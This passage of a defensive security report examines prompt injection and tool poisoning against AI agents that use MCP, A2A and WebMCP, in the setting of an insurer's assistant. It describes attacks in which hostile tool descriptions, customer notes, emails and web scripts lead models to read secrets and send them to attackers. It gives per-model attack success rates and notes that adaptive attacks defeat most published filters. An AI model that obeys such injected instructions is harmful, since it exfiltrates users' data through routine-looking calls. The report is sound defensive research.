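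An attack counted as successful if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the harmful action, whether or not the poisoned tool ran. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%), followed by Phi-4 (70.2%) and GPT-4o-mini (61.8%). The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. The other models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

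MCPTox recorded the calls that models proposed but did not check whether they led to harm. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models and ran the calls the models proposed. The tests took place on 22–24 July 2026 and covered 45 scenarios and 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used an agent framework, a library for building a host, and the twelfth called the model directly. In each run, the agent had an ordinary task and access to one legitimate and one hostile server. The researchers looked mainly for attempts to read a planted file or send data to a test address.

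The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict (22.9%). The test server confirmed that the planted secret had arrived in only 255, or 2.8% of the total. This lower figure understates the danger because many of the hostile tools recorded the call and sent nothing on, and a real attacker would already have had the data by that point.

| Attack success rate | Models |
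|---|---|
| Below 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 12–25% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%), Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%) |
| 28–39% | Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%), Ministral 3 14B (34.3%), GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%) |
| Above 40% | Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

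Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to mislead because they followed instructions better. The newer results show no consistent pattern. Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2.

The two studies also report very different attack success rates for DeepSeek-R1: above 60% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later test. They used different scenarios and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of the model. The drop from 72.8% to 22.9% is therefore not evidence of progress, especially since the first number is the worst model's rate and the second is an average.

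Choosing a resistant model still leaves some risk. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli also based their scenarios on published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar examples.

The choice of framework made less difference overall. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI 2.14.1 had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which 14 of the scenarios used. AG2 0.14.0 had a rate of only 4.6%, but its execution component rarely completed the models' outgoing calls. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for hostile text.

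Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, studied tools that change while an agent is working. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the browser, and other companies' scripts on the same page, such as advertising code, may be able to alter those tools. In June 2026, the team tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including an online checkout and a driver update.

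Replacing a legitimate tool with a hostile one of the same name sent data to the attacker in 94% or 100% of runs, depending on the method. Misleading descriptions worked less often, averaging between 36% and 61%, but would be harder to notice. The agent still finished the user's task in more than 80% of those runs, compared with fewer than 20% when the hostile tool replaced the real one. Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to their test tools, since a better imitation could have returned a valid result.

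It is less clear how much the read-only hint contributes by itself. In one test, the hint appeared to lead models to call a hostile tool 87% of the time, but that tool also had a more official-sounding name than the comparison tool. In another test, a tool marked read-only but with a different name succeeded in only 6% of runs.

The team used a stand-in script for WebMCP because Chrome's own version was not yet widely available. The rates may differ in a real browser, which adds its own security rules.

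### Servers as software packages

Developers often download and run an MCP server as a software package, which can expose the agent's host to the usual risks of third-party software. Someone may publish a package under a name that resembles a trusted one, or the owner of a safe package may later release a harmful update.

A package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, but Postmark had not published it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the package was sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The first fifteen versions had worked normally, and the copying began with version 1.0.16. The change was in the code, so a review of the tool's description would not have revealed it.

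In their February assessment, Anbiaee and colleagues pointed out that MCP did not require hosts to pin a version or check a signature, so someone could reinstall an old server and bring back flaws that its developers had already fixed. Version drift, in which connected components update at different times, was a problem in all four protocols they assessed. For MCP and A2A, they expected it mostly to cause errors and incompatibility. Even after the insurer approves a tool with one version of a library, the tool may behave differently with the next.

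There is little large-scale evidence about public servers. Shaikh and Montaruli cite another team's survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, which found that 40.55% had no authentication. They take this as a sign that hostile servers could plausibly operate alongside legitimate ones. But missing authentication mainly shows that strangers can call a server, not whether its operator is honest or its descriptions are accurate. Some servers may not need authentication because they offer only public information.

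Servers from honest publishers can also have security flaws. Shaikh and Montaruli report that the security company OX Security identified 14 catalogued vulnerabilities affecting MCP software, some of which let an attacker run code on another machine. The insurer would need to check for these flaws even after confirming who published a server.

### What the remedies can establish

The main remedies cover different parts of a tool's identity, and the current specifications make few of them compulsory.

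| Remedy | Position under current rules | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-bound names | MCP recommends that hosts tell apart tools from different servers, for instance with a prefix | The right provider may write a hostile description |
| Signed tool descriptions | MCP's list of tool fields includes no signature | The signer may be dishonest, or the code may change |
| Signed agent cards | A2A 1.0 allows a signature but does not require one | The caller must check it and know whose key to expect |
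| ANP identities | ANP ties an identifier to a web domain and a key | The domain's owner may be dishonest, or the agent may depend on unsafe software |
| Pinned versions | MCP allows a server to change its tool list over time | A remote operator can change its code without telling the host |
| Curated registries | Developers can publish MCP servers without an approval process | A review may miss a flaw or go out of date |

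A prefix is useful only if the host assigns it, because a hostile server could copy the name another server gives itself. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI*, describes an April 2026 change to OpenAI's coding agent that registers each MCP tool under an identifier from the user's configuration file. The Agno framework has offered a prefix for each server since November 2025, but developers have to turn it on. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) recommends the setting to anyone using several servers.

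Even with prefixes, the model can choose the wrong provider because of that provider's description. The insurer could prevent this with a rule in the host that sends customer lookups only to its own server, whichever provider the model chooses. The rule should identify the server by its configured connection. According to Model Context Protocol's July release post (2026), each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can use to decide whether to allow the call. A gateway that checked only this header could not distinguish two tools with the same name.

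Rejecting duplicate names, as Pydantic AI does, also stops some attacks. But two honest servers may both offer a tool called "search", as the MCP specification points out, and the insurer would then have to rename one or do without it. Rejecting duplicates also doesn't stop a hostile tool with a different name.

A signature on a tool description would reveal later changes, just as a signature on an agent card does, but the insurer would still need to know which key to expect. ANP's domain-based identifiers make this easier, but Anbiaee and colleagues warn that these checks may not cover the software underneath an ANP agent.

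Pinning works best for a package that the insurer runs itself. The insurer can approve one exact version, record a hash of its files and review each upgrade before installing it. Pinning would have kept an organisation on an earlier version of postmark-mcp until it chose to upgrade, but its review would then have had to find the change. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to watch for them.

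The insurer has less control over a server that another company hosts. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and input schema at first use, then comparing it whenever the host fetches the list again. The host should not wait for the server to announce a change, because a hostile operator can ignore MCP's recommendation to notify clients that have asked for such notices. The new specification also lets hosts keep a cached list for a period that the server suggests. This saves traffic, but the next refresh may bring in a different description. Neither hashing nor caching would detect new code behind an unchanged description.

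Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious instructions catches some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as to point the model to a newer replacement. In many of the scenarios the scanner missed, the hostile text was worded as a policy or came from somewhere other than the description, including returned data.

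To limit what a hostile tool could do, Lee and colleagues linked each WebMCP tool name to the web origin that registered it and refused later registrations of that name from other origins. They also restricted the data that other companies' tools could receive. Together, these defences reduced successful attacks to zero in the five main conditions. In most attempts the agent still called the target tool, but the attacker received no data.

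The team simulated these checks outside the browser, so the result may not carry over directly to real browsers. Browsers normally treat a script loaded into a page as part of that page, even when another company wrote it. A defence in a real browser would have to track which company supplied each script and which company had the right to a given tool name. The data limits are easier to apply elsewhere, as in the filter on the insurer's requests to the verification firm.

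A curated registry would give the insurer's developers a short list of approved servers. Its value depends on what the reviewers examine and how often they repeat the review, so each entry should record the approved version, the expected server address and the date of the last check. The official MCP registry is too large for the insurer to treat a listing as proof that someone has carefully reviewed the server.

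Shaikh and Montaruli's attempts to report these weaknesses suggest that organisations cannot assume their suppliers will handle them. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said the host should review tool calls. LangChain said its library was meant to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes Haystack, expected users to vet outside servers. These positions are defensible for each product, since the developers of a general-purpose library cannot know which providers a customer trusts. But they leave the insurer's host team responsible for checking every server it connects, unless a contract assigns that work to someone else.

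## Instructions hidden in tool responses

Even if the insurer checks every server it connects, a record from its own customer database may include a note that a customer wrote to influence the assistant. This can happen when the server is genuine, the tool's description is accurate, and the code does what the insurer approved.

In tool-response injection, someone places instructions in data that a tool returns, and the model follows them. Researchers often use the broader term indirect prompt injection, which also covers outside text that reaches a model without a tool call, such as a document the host loads automatically. A false statement in a record is a different problem. If a customer lies about having moved, the assistant may repeat the lie, as a clerk might. The text is an injection only if it changes the assistant's task, for instance by leading it to look up another customer.

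| | User's hostile prompt | Tool poisoning | Tool-response injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The person giving the assistant its task | Whoever controls a tool's name or description | Anyone who can write in data that a tool returns |
| When the model reads it | When the user sends it | When the host loads the tool list | After a call has returned |
| Whether the server is honest | It can be | Usually not | It can be |
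| When the insurer can check | When it sets the user's permissions | When it approves or updates the tool | Each time data arrives |

The insurer can read a tool's description in advance and check it for later changes, but it cannot do the same with customer records, because new text arrives every day and there is no approved version to compare it with.

### From a customer's note to a harmful call

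Instructions that a customer types into a form may sit in the database for months. When an employee later asks an ordinary question, the model calls the customer lookup, and the server correctly returns the whole record, including the instructions. If the model treats them as part of its task, its next call may do something the employee didn't ask for, such as fetching a second customer's record or sending data to an outside address.

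An instruction hidden in a tool response stays in the agent's context, so the harmful call it triggers may come several steps later and may go to a different server from the one that returned the response. An investigator who looks only at that call will find a permitted tool, valid inputs and an employee who was properly logged in.

Free-text fields are the obvious place to hide instructions, but other parts of a tool response can carry them too. Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a tool can also return images, audio and links to further material that the host may fetch. The specification recommends passing a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its next attempt, and an error message may quote the record that caused it. Structured results have the same problem, since a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as a block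 of text for older clients.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material and put some of that material into a web address, which the employee's software then loaded. The employee did not have to click on anything. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) and said that no customers had been affected.

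EchoLeak did not depend on MCP, and it exfiltrated data through the display of an answer rather than through a tool call. A threat model that lists only tools as exfiltration routes would not cover this attack.

MCP makes it easier to build a system with this weakness. The Model Context Protocol project's March post on tool annotations describes how researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The attack combined an MCP calendar server with a separate tool that could run code on the user's machine. The project considers the code-running tool decisive, because any agent with unrestricted command-line access is exposed in this way, however it got that access. This attack was a demonstration, but *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, reports that data leaks have already occurred in deployments of MCP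 and other agent software.

### Why valid messages and encryption do not prevent it

The usual protections for messages don't help, because the message is valid. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the record between the server and the host, but the note was already in the record before it was sent. The host's access token proves that the host may read the record, but not who wrote the notes field. A schema check confirms only that the field contains text.

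Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, reached a similar conclusion about verified identities. Their method, AgentThread, turns a protocol's written rules into a formal model. A program then searches the model for sequences of up to twelve operations that break a security property, and the team replays those sequences on real software where possible. In two models that combined ANP with another protocol, ANP's cryptographic identities confirmed who the agents were but did not limit what their messages contained. End-to-end encryption between agents can make inspection harder, because a gateway between them cannot read the messages.

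The same applies to the messages and artifacts that the insurer receives through A2A, even if the verification firm is honest. While checking the address, the firm's agent might read the customer's website, pick up instructions there and copy them into the artifact. The insurer would then receive hostile text from a partner it had correctly identified. Hostile text could also pass from the insurer to the firm, if the insurer's request included the customer's notes.

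Because the remote agent is opaque, the insurer cannot tell which sentences in an artifact came from the firm and which from a web page. The two could agree that the firm will return its result in fixed fields, such as "match" or "no match" and a date. Any commentary could then go to the employee without passing through the model.

There is less test evidence for A2A than for MCP. Zheng and colleagues did not apply their content-integrity check to A2A. They modelled text from an MCP tool entering an A2A task, and in that model the text could lead to one agent gaining more authority than it was given, but they did not reproduce this path in running software.

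### The duty to sanitise tool outputs

MCP's rules cover returned text very briefly. The specification of 25 November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. The July 2026 specification repeats both points without defining "sanitize", and the draft of the next version has the same wording.

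Zheng and colleagues tested the requirement on version 1.26.0 of MCP's software development kit, the library developers use to build servers and clients. Five texts containing injected instructions passed through the kit's tool-call path unchanged. The team also tested three of the project's reference servers, which developers use as examples. The web-fetching server returned all five of its test texts unchanged, and the database and Git servers each returned all three of theirs. These results show that the software delivers hostile text to the host, but not how often a model then follows it.

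The team classifies the result as a breach of the specification because the rule is compulsory. This is fair for the reference servers but less convincing for the development kit, since the rule applies to servers, which other people build with the kit. A general-purpose library cannot distinguish a field that holds a company's own reference number from one that holds a stranger's message.

The finding probably still holds. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists version 2.3.0 of the Python kit. Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2* describes stricter checks on message structure, which make a client reject replies that do not fit the protocol's format, but it does not mention cleaning the text inside a valid reply. The new version does sanitise unexpected errors in low-level servers, so the model receives a generic message instead of the details. According to Model Context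 Protocol's *Migration Guide*, functions that the guide does not list behave as they did in version 1. Confirming the finding would require repeating the tests on version 2.

#### What sanitising free text could mean

Sanitising text for a web page means replacing the characters that a browser would treat as the start of a command, so that the browser displays the text as plain text. There is no equivalent list of characters to replace for a language model, because almost any sentence could work as an instruction in the right context.

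Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would also damage the data. "Please call before noon" is an instruction that the insurer's staff need to see, and a support ticket may contain mostly such instructions.

Some narrower measures are well defined. A server can strip out invisible characters and hidden page markup, so that the model reads only what a person would see. It can also return a status from a fixed list instead of free text, or leave out fields that the task doesn't require. The insurer's address check needs only a name and address, so the lookup tool could omit the notes, though an assistant that summarises those notes would still have to read them.

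Another possible defence is to label untrusted text. *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*, by the security company Arcjet, describes a rule that fields containing Arcjet's own guidance must never include untrusted text. Arcjet builds the guidance from values that its server controls, such as counters and fixed templates, and puts raw evidence in fields marked as untrusted. An attacker's words therefore cannot appear as Arcjet's advice. But the model still reads the untrusted fields, and the protection there depends on the model treating their contents as untrusted.

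Standard labels for MCP were under discussion in March 2026. One proposal would let a server mark a tool's output as possibly unsafe, and another, from GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitivity more generally. According to Model Context Protocol, a label does not make a model resist injection. It is useful because the host can require more approvals once untrusted text has entered the session.

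The division of work between server and host complicates all of these measures. The insurer's database server can identify which fields customers fill in, while the host has information about what the model could do after reading them. A good decision about a piece of text needs both facts, but MCP has no settled way for the server to tell the host which fields customers fill in. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency looks to careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools to make MCP systems secure by default.

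### Whether MCP itself raises the success rate

If the weakness lies in how models read text, it should not matter much whether the text came through MCP or through the insurer's own code. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, point out that function calling and plugins are older than MCP and share many of its vulnerabilities. Two studies have compared MCP with direct function calls, and they report opposite headline results.

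In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) adapted 710 scenarios from existing benchmarks and added 137 of their own. They ran the scenarios through five MCP servers and, where an equivalent existed, through direct function calls, keeping the tools, injected text and prompting method the same. Attacks succeeded twice as often with MCP as with direct function calls.

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found a lower overall attack success rate with MCP. They used default configurations and a wider range of attacks, including attempts to intercept messages and add unauthorised tools. The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged the results, and its verdicts agreed well with human experts' verdicts on a sample of 300.

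| | Maloyan and Namiot | Gasmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 847 | 3,250 |
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | Seven, including o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 |
| All attacks, function calling | 26.4% | 73.5% |
| All attacks, MCP | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Attacks on the model, function calling | 28.4% (manipulated tool responses) | 59% (hostile prompts and tool responses) |
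| Attacks on the model, MCP | 52.1% (manipulated tool responses) | 68.3% (hostile prompts and tool responses) |

Most of the disagreement disappears in the last two rows. Gasmi and colleagues divided their attacks into those aimed at the model and those aimed at the surrounding software. The software attacks succeeded 88% of the time against function calling and 57% of the time against MCP. The overall rates are close to a simple average of the two groups: (59 + 88) / 2 = 73.5 for function calling and (68.3 + 57) / 2 = 62.6 for MCP. Function calling therefore looks worse overall because of attackers who can tamper with the application's own traffic, which a customer filling in a form cannot do. Both studies found that attacks on the model succeeded more often with MCP.

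The size of the increase is much less certain, at about 9 percentage points in one study and 24 in the other. Gasmi and colleagues also give two sets of success rates for simple, single-step attacks. The first set has 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP. The second has 45.3% for function calling and 38.7% for MCP, which makes MCP's rate the lower of the two.

The figures from Maloyan and Namiot also need care. They summarise MCP's effect as raising attack success rates by "23–41%", but these are percentage points, and the range leaves out an increase of 16.6 points for instructions in files and other resources. For tool responses, the rate rose by 23.7 points, a relative increase of more than 80%. Their overall rate for MCP may also include attacks through sampling, a feature that let a server request text from the host's model. Sampling attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time and had no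 counterpart in the function-calling tests, so including them would make the comparison uneven.

In the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can no longer send the host a sampling request unprompted. It can only include one in its reply to a call, so the earlier 67.2% figure may not apply to current systems.

Neither study establishes why MCP would make a model easier to mislead. The model receives only the context that the host assembles, so any difference must come from that context, such as the layout of the results or the number of tool descriptions around them, or from what the host allows the model to do next. Two hosts could both use MCP and differ in all of these. So the insurer would gain little by replacing its MCP server with its own function call if the assistant still read the same notes.

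Maloyan and Namiot also tested AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that adds signed statements of what each server may do, authenticates messages and requires the user's approval before data moves between servers. With AttestMCP, the success rate of attacks using manipulated tool responses fell from 52.1% to 14.2%. Signing a response does not change its text, and they did not measure the effect of each part separately. They attribute most of the remaining successes to hostile text in legitimately retrieved content, which they believe no protocol can eliminate.

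### How often current models follow injected text

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, was long the standard test of this problem. It contains 629 security test cases, in which an agent performs ordinary tasks while some of the data its tools return contains an attacker's instructions. Maloyan and Namiot cite attack success rates below 25% against the best agent in AgentDojo's original results, and between 24% and 48% against GPT-4 in InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. Those results are now outdated, but Maloyan and Namiot adapted their 710 scenarios from the two benchmarks' test cases.

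Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of July 2026 are a better guide to current models, although their attacker ran a hostile server and often used tool descriptions, so the rates for hostile text from an honest server could differ. Their highest attack success rate was more than a hundred times the lowest, 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. The largest increase that Maloyan and Namiot measured between function calling and MCP was about threefold. An organisation is therefore likely to gain more from choosing a resistant model than from changing protocol.

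A low rate in such a test does not mean that an attacker will fail, because the attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.004, an average of one attempt in 250 succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one version of a text may resist all similar versions, which would lower the figure, while an attacker who learns from each failure would raise it. Because the chance of success depends on the number of attempts, a published rate needs that number beside it. The insurer also has to consider how easy it is to make an attempt. Anyone can fill in a public form a hundred times, but opening a hundred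 customer accounts takes more effort and is easier to notice.

Task length also matters. Gasmi and colleagues built attacks with up to five linked steps, each depending on the success of the one before. The longest reached success rates of 91–96%, compared with around 50% for most simple attacks. The models also refused less often as the attacks went on, with the refusal rate falling from 50% to 32% for function calling on Microsoft's Azure service, for example. Some of these attacks relied on access to several parts of the system, which an outsider writing in a record would not have. The models are also more than a year old, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

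### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Two common defences make injection less likely to work. Developers can train a model to give text from tools less authority than the user's request. An organisation can also filter tool responses before they enter the model's context, usually with a set of rules or a second model that checks the text for instructions.

Anthropic's newer models resist tool poisoning better, which suggests that training can help, but greater ability alone may not. In 2025 tests by Gasmi and colleagues, models trained to reason step by step refused more attacks, while attacks succeeded most often against capable models such as Claude 3.5 (75%) and GPT-4.1 (72%).

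A written warning to the model is a weaker measure. When Maloyan and Namiot instructed models never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. Both the warning and the attacker's instructions reach the model as text, and the model may follow either.

An organisation can add filters without changing the model, but they produce false alarms. A filter with the 7.2% false-alarm rate of Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would stop 720 of every 10,000 harmless customer records. The insurer would need staff to review them or would have to make the filter less strict. Gasmi and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-configured filters reduced successful attacks on the model by 40%, which is useful but leaves most of them.

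These figures mostly come from fixed collections of attacks that were not designed to defeat the particular defence being tested. A determined attacker can study a defence and adjust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting the attacks to each defence. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. With the adapted attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve.

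Training and filters are still useful despite that result, because many attackers will reuse published text and give up if it fails, and the defences stop much of that. But the result makes a supplier's figure hard to interpret unless the supplier also states whether the attackers knew about the defence and could try again. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that they did not test AttestMCP against anyone trying to get around it, so the low attack success rates they report are a best case.

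Agents are also harder to filter than chatbots. A chatbot filter can look for harmful answers, but an agent can do harm through a tool call that looks routine. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, that defences built for systems that only take in and produce text do not transfer cleanly to systems that act. At the insurer, the assistant routinely fetches customer records. Whether a particular fetch is harmful depends on whether the employee's request called for it, and a filter cannot determine that from the returned text alone.

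The insurer should therefore assume that an injection will eventually succeed, even with a resistant model and a good filter. In its threat rating, likelihood depends on who can write in the records and how often they can try, and impact depends on what the assistant can do after reading the text.

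## Permissions, credentials and delegation between agents

Two checks limit what the insurer's assistant can do once a hostile note has misled it. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Even after the customer database has authenticated the assistant, it must still check whether the assistant is allowed to read the requested record.

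Both checks rely on credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the parties to an MCP connection may span several systems and organisations. A mistake by any of them can give an agent more access than the insurer intended.

### Tokens, scopes and revocation

When an employee first asks about a customer, the host may have no token for the database server. If so, the database server rejects the request and directs the host to an authorisation server, which handles the login and issues tokens. The employee logs in there and approves the access, and the host attaches the resulting token to every later request.

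The approval covers one or more scopes, or named permissions, such as reading customer records. Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules, the server should list the required scopes when it refuses the first request. If the assistant later tries to correct an address with a read-only token, the server should name the missing scope, and the host can ask the employee to approve it.

If the server does not specify which scopes are needed, the host should request all those the server advertises. The specification leaves the choice to the authorisation server and the user, on the grounds that a general-purpose host cannot judge which scopes a task needs. An employee who approves such requests out of habit would give the assistant every advertised scope. Under the specification, the advertised list should contain only the minimum for basic use, so the assistant's access depends on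 how carefully the server's developer wrote that list.

Even a narrow scope usually limits a token to a type of action rather than to one customer's data. A token for reading customer records may give access to all of them unless the server applies a further rule.

A token also has an audience, the server that should accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every MCP server to reject tokens meant for other services. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for the insurer's meeting-room calendar could use it to open the customer database. A server also must not pass the host's token to another service. If the customer database queries a credit agency, it needs a separate token from the agency's authorisation server.

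A token expires at a fixed time but can be revoked earlier, for instance when an employee leaves. MCP servers must refuse expired tokens, but the July 2026 rules only recommend that tokens be short-lived. A ten-minute lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but less so if the thief also has the refresh token, which the host uses to obtain new access tokens. The authorisation server must therefore regularly replace the refresh tokens of applications that cannot keep a secret, such as many desktop programs.

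Closing the assistant's window may not end its access. In their AgentThread analysis of the November 2025 specification, Zheng and colleagues found that a session could open and close while its credential remained valid, with no attacker involved. They called this a gap rather than a breach, because MCP recommended limits on token lifetime but did not specify revocation. A2A did not require revocation either, so the insurer has to arrange it through its own login system.

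The November 2025 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification made authorisation optional, so some connections use none. Under the same specification, servers that communicate with the host through a local program's input and output (stdio) should take their credentials from the computer's environment. Those credentials may be a key that a developer saved months ago, with broad access and no expiry date.

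### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose the insurer's assistant logs in to the database under its own account, which can read every record. A claims handler who may see only certain customers asks about a customer outside that group. The server accepts the assistant's valid token and returns the record. The customer who hides instructions in a note exploits the same weakness, with even fewer rights than the claims handler.

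MCP's rules address a version of the problem that arises when an MCP server acts as a proxy, connecting many hosts to another company's service. If the proxy uses one fixed identity for all of them, that company may remember the user's earlier approval of the proxy and not ask again. A stranger's host could then benefit from an approval the user gave for a different host. The rules therefore require the proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered host before it forwards the login.

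Neither this consent step nor the audience check helps when the assistant itself is the deputy, because the token is genuine and has reached the right server. The insurer can reduce the problem by having the authorisation server issue tokens for the employee instead of the assistant. The database can then apply the employee's own limits, so the claims handler gains no extra access by asking the assistant.

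A hostile note could still lead the assistant to look up any record the employee is allowed to see, which might be thousands. A rule in the host could narrow this access further by allowing lookups only for the customer number in the employee's request. Some legitimate tasks, such as comparing two customers with the same address, would then need extra approval.

### Why delegated rights must shrink or stay the same

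The insurer's assistant delegates the address check to the verification firm's agent, which may delegate part of it again. The rights an agent passes on for a task must be a subset of the rights it received for that task. If D₁ is the set of rights the assistant gives the firm's agent and D₂ is the set that agent passes on, the rule is

D₂ ⊆ D₁

Suppose the firm's agent hires a third agent to search company registers. The firm also holds an older token that the insurer issued for a yearly review of all business customers. The firm's agent attaches this token to the new task because it works.

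| Delegation | Rights passed on | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant to the firm's agent | Read the address of customer 4711 until 5 p.m. | Yes |
| Firm's agent to the search agent, as intended | Read the address of customer 4711 until 5 p.m. | Yes |
| Firm's agent to the search agent, with the older token | Read the address of any business customer until the end of the year | No |

The search agent now has access to more customers, and for longer, than the assistant allowed. The insurer's server returns any address the search agent requests because the token is genuine, unexpired, and has the right audience and scope.

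The firm was entitled to the wider access, but for different work. A check of everything the firm's agent holds would therefore find no problem, so the insurer has to apply the rule task by task. A server with information about the whole chain, including reliable information about the original task, could limit access to the rights that appear in both grants, D₁ ∩ D₂, which here is the address of customer 4711 until 5 p.m.

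The A2A specification has no rule limiting the scope of delegation. Zheng and colleagues found a sequence in their formal model in which one agent delegated a right and the recipient passed on more than it had received. They reproduced the problem with version 0.3.25 of A2A's development kit. They describe it as a design gap, not a breach, because the software violated no A2A rule.

### What A2A's own rules allow

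In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed the text of A2A 1.0.0 but did not test any product built on it. They used Claude models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, of which 283 described a state or a change of state. From these they built a finite-state machine that maps the 37 states an exchange can be in and the 76 permitted moves between them. They then used a model to search for sequences of permitted moves that would defeat one of the specification's security goals.

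The team assumed that everyone follows every requirement and recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards. They counted only weaknesses that remained under those conditions, which excludes problems a careful administrator could solve by changing a setting.

Five search runs produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and removed one duplicate. The team reports a precision of 11/15, or 73.3%. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find weaknesses given the specification but not the map, all nine suggestions failed the same checks.

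The team also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. This measure combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds. With a precision of 0.733, the score requires a recall of 100%:

F1 = 2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

That recall covers only the candidates the search had already produced. Nobody had an independent list of A2A's weaknesses, so the score does not show how many the search missed.

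| Stage of the exchange | Confirmed weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | No proof of claimed skills; unclear rules on which signing keys to trust |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Carrying out the task | Updates can continue after revocation; results sent in pieces lack an integrity check; conditions can change between a check and the action; unverified addresses for notifications |
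| Pausing for information or approval | Authorisation can grow beyond its original scope; the original requester's identity is lost; agents can wait for one another in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

The insurer's server could not apply the delegation rule in the three-agent example because the original requester's identity had been lost. A2A establishes identity separately for each connection. The search agent can therefore identify the verification firm's agent as the sender of the task, but A2A gives it no standard way to determine that the request began with the insurer's employee.

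The same problem affects requests for approval. If the search agent needs access to a paid company register, it pauses the task and requests credentials. The request passes through the firm's agent to the assistant and then to the employee, who sees only that the assistant is requesting access. If the employee provides the credentials, the firm's agent could keep a copy and reuse it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original requester and each agent in the chain. They also recommend tying credentials to one audience and one holder, so that an intermediate agent could not reuse them. Every participating company would have to support this, so the team wants the rule in A2A itself. Until then, the insurer can require the firm to do the check without subcontracting, or have its own staff enter credentials only on the register's website.

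The weakness in how A2A handles conversations is easier for a single company to fix. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier so that an agent can use earlier messages. The specification ties each task to the client that created it, but does not require the same for contexts. If the verification firm also works for a rival insurer, the rival's agent could send a task with the first insurer's context identifier and receive an answer based on the first insurer's data. The rival's messages would also remain in the context and could influence later answers.

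The rival would first need a valid identifier, which is hard to get if the firm uses long random values but easier if identifiers appear in shared logs. The firm could prevent this by recording who created each context and refusing access to everyone else. The specification does not require this check, but developers can add it.

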